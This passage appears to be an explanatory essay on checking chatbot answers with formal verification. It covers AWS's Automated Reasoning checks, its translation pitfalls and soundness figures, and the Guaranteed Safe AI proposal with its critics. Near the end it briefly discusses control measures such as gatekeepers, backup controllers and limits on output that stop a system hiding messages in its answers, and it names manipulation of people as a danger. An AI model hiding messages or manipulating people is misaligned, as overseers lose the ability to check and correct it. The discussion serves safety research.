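The service tests for IMPOSSIBLE before VALID because contradictory premises would make any answer vacuously valid.

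A checker can return SATISFIABLE for an answer that is plainly wrong. In an example from An and colleagues, a senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot says no. The ordinary senior price is $35.75, but the park also sells credits at 60 cents for each dollar of admission. A visitor who buys $15 of credits pays about $35.34 in total, even though using credits reduces the senior discount, so the chatbot is wrong. The solver finds one scenario with credits and one without, so it returns SATISFIABLE, meaning that the claim could be true or false. Two Claude models judged the same answer without a solver and approved it.

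A VALID verdict covers only the parts of the text that the models translated. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy model has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the checker might return VALID and list the fake note separately as an untranslated premise. The sample code in AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* combines several verdicts by taking the most severe, and it ranks NO_TRANSLATIONS as less severe than VALID. An answer with one valid claim and one untranslated part therefore counts as valid overall, unless the application also checks the untranslated parts, as AWS recommends.

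The service reports verdicts but does not block anything. If a developer forgets to mark the text that needs checking, some types of request succeed with no error and no check. As with ESC/Java2, the absence of an error does not mean that the checker approved the input.

### One employee, two translations

Suppose an employer grants parental leave after 12 months' employment and not before. The policy model contains the rule that an employee is eligible if and only if tenureMonths is at least 12. An employee writes, "I've worked here for a year, with a break. Can I take parental leave?" She worked for five months, left for two, and came back five months ago. The chatbot answers yes.

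One translation counts from her first day and sets tenureMonths to 12. The solver finds that 12 is at least 12 and returns VALID. Another counts only her current period of employment and sets tenureMonths to 5. The solver finds that 5 is less than 12 and returns INVALID. The solver is right both times, but it has answered two different questions. Only the employer can settle which one matches the policy. (If the rule said only that 12 months is enough, without ruling out shorter periods, the second verdict would be SATISFIABLE.)

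If the three models translate the break differently, the service correctly returns TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS. If they all produce 12, it returns VALID with the highest possible confidence, even if the employer requires continuous employment. This could easily happen, because all three models receive the same description. AWS's model description of tenureMonths specifies continuous employment, which gives 5 here, but it also includes an instruction to convert years of service into months, which gives 12.

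The mistake can also occur earlier, when a model translates the policy. If the original document mentions only "12 months' employment", the model has to choose a meaning, perhaps without anyone noticing. Translating each answer three times cannot expose that choice, because all three translations use the same policy model.

### What Amazon's 99 per cent measures

Soundness is normally a yes-or-no property, but An and colleagues define it as a rate, the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. They aim for at least 99 per cent. They chose this measure because their customers want to know how likely a given request is to be wrongly approved.

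Their test data came from ConditionalQA, a set of questions whose answers are correct only under stated conditions. The original answers supplied 377 valid examples. The researchers created most of the other 186 by removing conditions, contradicting the answers or merging incompatible ones. They also included 14 questions that the documents do not answer. They ran each example three times, for 1,689 decisions, using policy models that nobody had reviewed. The table compares versions of the service with language models that judged the answers directly.

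| Checker | Correct approvals (of 1,131) | Wrong approvals (of 558) | Soundness | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 7.8% |
| Service, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 6.8% |
| Service, all three agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| Three model judges, all agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 7.6% |
| One judge with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 7.3% |

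By this definition, a checker that approved nothing would score 100 per cent for soundness, and one that approved everything would score 67 per cent on this data. The strictest version of the service scored 99.4 per cent, but it approved only 15 per cent of the correct answers, and about one in 18 of its approvals was wrong. The single judge's approvals were only slightly less reliable, and it approved almost four times as many correct answers.

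Requiring three matching translations instead of one prevented 17 wrong approvals but also 148 correct ones. Most of those 148 probably became TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS, though the published figures group together all verdicts other than VALID. An and colleagues consider this trade-off reasonable in regulated industries, since the chatbot can revise its answer or pass the question to a person.

AWS's marketing is harder to justify. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure. On the researchers' benchmark, the strictest version detected 14.9 per cent of correct responses. Its overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4 per cent.

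### Why the figure is an estimate

The 99.4 per cent figure was estimated from a sample, not proved for all inputs. Even if all 1,689 decisions had been independent, ten wrong approvals would be consistent with a true rate from about 98.9 to 99.7 per cent. The real uncertainty is larger, because the decisions come from three runs of the same 563 examples.

The estimate also depends on the mix of answers. In the test, two thirds of the answers were correct. If a chatbot were right only one time in ten and the service's error rates stayed the same, the service's soundness would drop only to 98.4 per cent. But about half of its approvals would be wrong, according to the acceptance formula for unsound checkers. The error rates could change too, because the test used mechanically altered answers, which An and colleagues acknowledge may not resemble the mistakes that language models make.

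The 99.4 per cent figure also describes single attempts, whereas AWS encourages developers to return the service's feedback to the chatbot and check the revised answer. On the same benchmark, up to ten rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 10.5 to 23.6 per cent. The researchers then had two other checkers assess the revised answers, which put the service's soundness at 89.9 and 93.9 per cent. Those checkers make mistakes, so the true rate may be higher, but there is no evidence that it is still 99.4 per cent. The service did much better than the other four methods on the 14 questions with no answer in the documents. It eventually approved an answer to one of them, while the others approved answers to between 9 and 14.

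In a case study of Ryanair's refund policy, several person-hours of human review of the policy model raised correct approvals from 11 to 20 out of 44 and cut wrong approvals from two to none. However, the test included only 18 incorrect answers, so a checker with a false-acceptance rate as high as 15 per cent could still plausibly have approved none of them.

The review also found faults that a solver can help people find. Under a general rule, passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, but a later section of the policy makes an exception for those denied boarding. The language model had translated both as absolute rules, so a question about denied boarding got the result IMPOSSIBLE. Another fault was in the policy itself, which is unclear about whether a passenger who travels after a five-hour delay can still claim a refund.

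### Other evidence on automatic translation

Research outside Amazon also points to translation as the weak step. In *Divide and Translate*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that the solver that receives the translation is sound, but language models have difficulty translating problems into first-order logic.

Measuring this difficulty requires reference translations, which are often unreliable. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) studies translation into a logic for statements about sequences of events, such as "the car stops before it turns". It removed 48.43 per cent of the data in existing benchmarks because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. (The audit of CLEVER's program specifications had a similar result.) On the two strictest sets that remained, NeuroSTAR's system scored 96.4 and 100 per cent. These high scores are for sentences with a clear meaning, but real policies also contain sentences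 like those removed.

When they moved on to driving laws, the main obstacle was missing vocabulary. A formula can use only the basic statements that somebody has defined, so if none of them means "the road ahead is clear", no translation can express a rule about whether the road is clear. The fake doctor's note causes the same problem for Amazon's service.

Without a reference formula, researchers have to look for signs of a bad translation. *FOL-Proof* (2026) describes several systems that translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the original. This catches a dropped condition, but it can miss an ambiguity. For example, "12 months' employment" might be translated into tenureMonths ≥ 12 and then back into "at least 12 months of employment", which matches the original but doesn't settle how to treat a break in employment.

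Concrete cases can reveal more. In *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, Raza and Milic-Frayling have a language model generate specific examples of each rule, and a solver checks that the formula agrees with them. An example about an employee who left and came back could expose the wrong meaning of tenureMonths, provided the model generates that example and labels it correctly. They report near-perfect precision, but only on the cases that pass the check. As with Amazon's matching translations, the system becomes more reliable by leaving more questions undecided.

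The problem remains when the rules concern software. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) proposes that AI agents translate a program and its specification into the language of an established verifier, which then checks the agents' proofs. It warns that this is not end-to-end verification of the original program, because nobody has formally proved that all the translations are correct.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

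A leave policy involves a few variables, but *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking an AI system's effects on the world in a similar way. It defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which rests on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification states which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier establishes that the system meets the specification in the modelled world, either with certainty or with a bound on the probability of failure.

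The guarantee might be that a piece of equipment has at most a 1 per cent chance of exceeding 15°C. If the world model leaves out a source of heat, the verifier's proof can be correct for that model while the real chance is higher than 1 per cent, just as the solver correctly approved the employee's leave with tenureMonths set to 12.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that this gap cannot be closed for the most important threats. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification on the lander's software, but the proof did not cover the landing. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure on Mars missions.

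Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has some 36 trillion. Misinformation may be even harder to model, since nobody can know in advance who will read a chatbot's answer or how they will use it. It is also hard to define, because a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says that the biological modelling would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

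### Replies to the critics

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the proposal but accepts that every guarantee is about a model. Its central reply is that the model can be imprecise as long as it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that could really happen, along with some things that could not. For example, if a model specifies only that a temperature is below 50 degrees, a proof based on it holds as long as the real temperature is below 50. The certificate for a system with an unknown disturbance of limited size works the same way.

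For viruses, the defence suggests checking whether any viral protein could interact with a protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. If none can, the virus cannot infect anyone, so the checker does not need to simulate a body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but these false alarms are safe.

This answers Dickson's argument about simulating whole bodies, but only for harm through viral entry. Dickson also mentions DNA inserted directly into human cells with gene-editing tools, which a test for viral entry would not cover. An overapproximation is sound only if it includes every route to harm, and a proof within the model cannot show that the list of routes is complete.

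The defence also relies on monitoring. If observations depart from the model's predictions, a simpler backup controller takes over. The verifier then has to prove only that the system can be brought back to safety over the next few steps, which is much easier than proving that it will stay safe indefinitely. The guarantee depends on the model's assumptions, and monitoring can test some of them. This answers Hatfield-Dodds's objection, in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. Monitoring helps only if the deviation shows up while the backup can still prevent the harm.

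The two sides are closer on scope. The defence concedes that natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of a safe chatbot, and recommends the method for areas with well-understood science, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates restrict the proposal to such closed domains when defending its feasibility, but then claim it is necessary for powerful AI in general. He calls it "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. Another commenter asks how anyone could soundly overapproximate human psychology, since the defence lists manipulation of people among the dangers of the systems it has in mind. The defence proposes limiting what such a system can output, for example by accepting a solution only with a proof that it is the unique correct one, so the system cannot hide a message in its choice of answer. This works only for tasks that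 people can specify precisely enough to allow such limits.

### Developments in 2025 and 2026

The largest test of the proposal is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple led at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he cancelled a planned phase to develop specialised AI for the programme because general models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon acquire most of the necessary skills anyway.

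In the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, its new director, Nora Ammann, moves the £18 million set aside for that phase into modelling and verification tools. She also judges international agreement on gatekeepers less likely to come in time, and makes cybersecurity the first application. The approach has a record of success in that field. An earlier American programme, HACMS, used formally verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, which withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Dickson accepts that proofs work for software, however, so success there would not settle the dispute over open-ended harms. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs, and part of the programme is developing ways for people to examine them.

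Other researchers hope to learn world models from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that such models should be open to formal analysis, and cites work in which researchers could measure the error of a learned abstraction. That measurement can justify a guarantee only if it also bounds the error in situations outside the data. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, even a system that predicts accurately can make unsafe decisions because of faulty observations, poor evaluation of the predicted outcomes, or errors in carrying out the plan.

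There is also a theoretical limit on how general a guaranteed system can be. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. They define a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and generally intelligent if it always matches or exceeds human ability. These definitions are strict, and the result still allows a safe and trusted system, such as a power grid controller, that falls short of people on some tasks.
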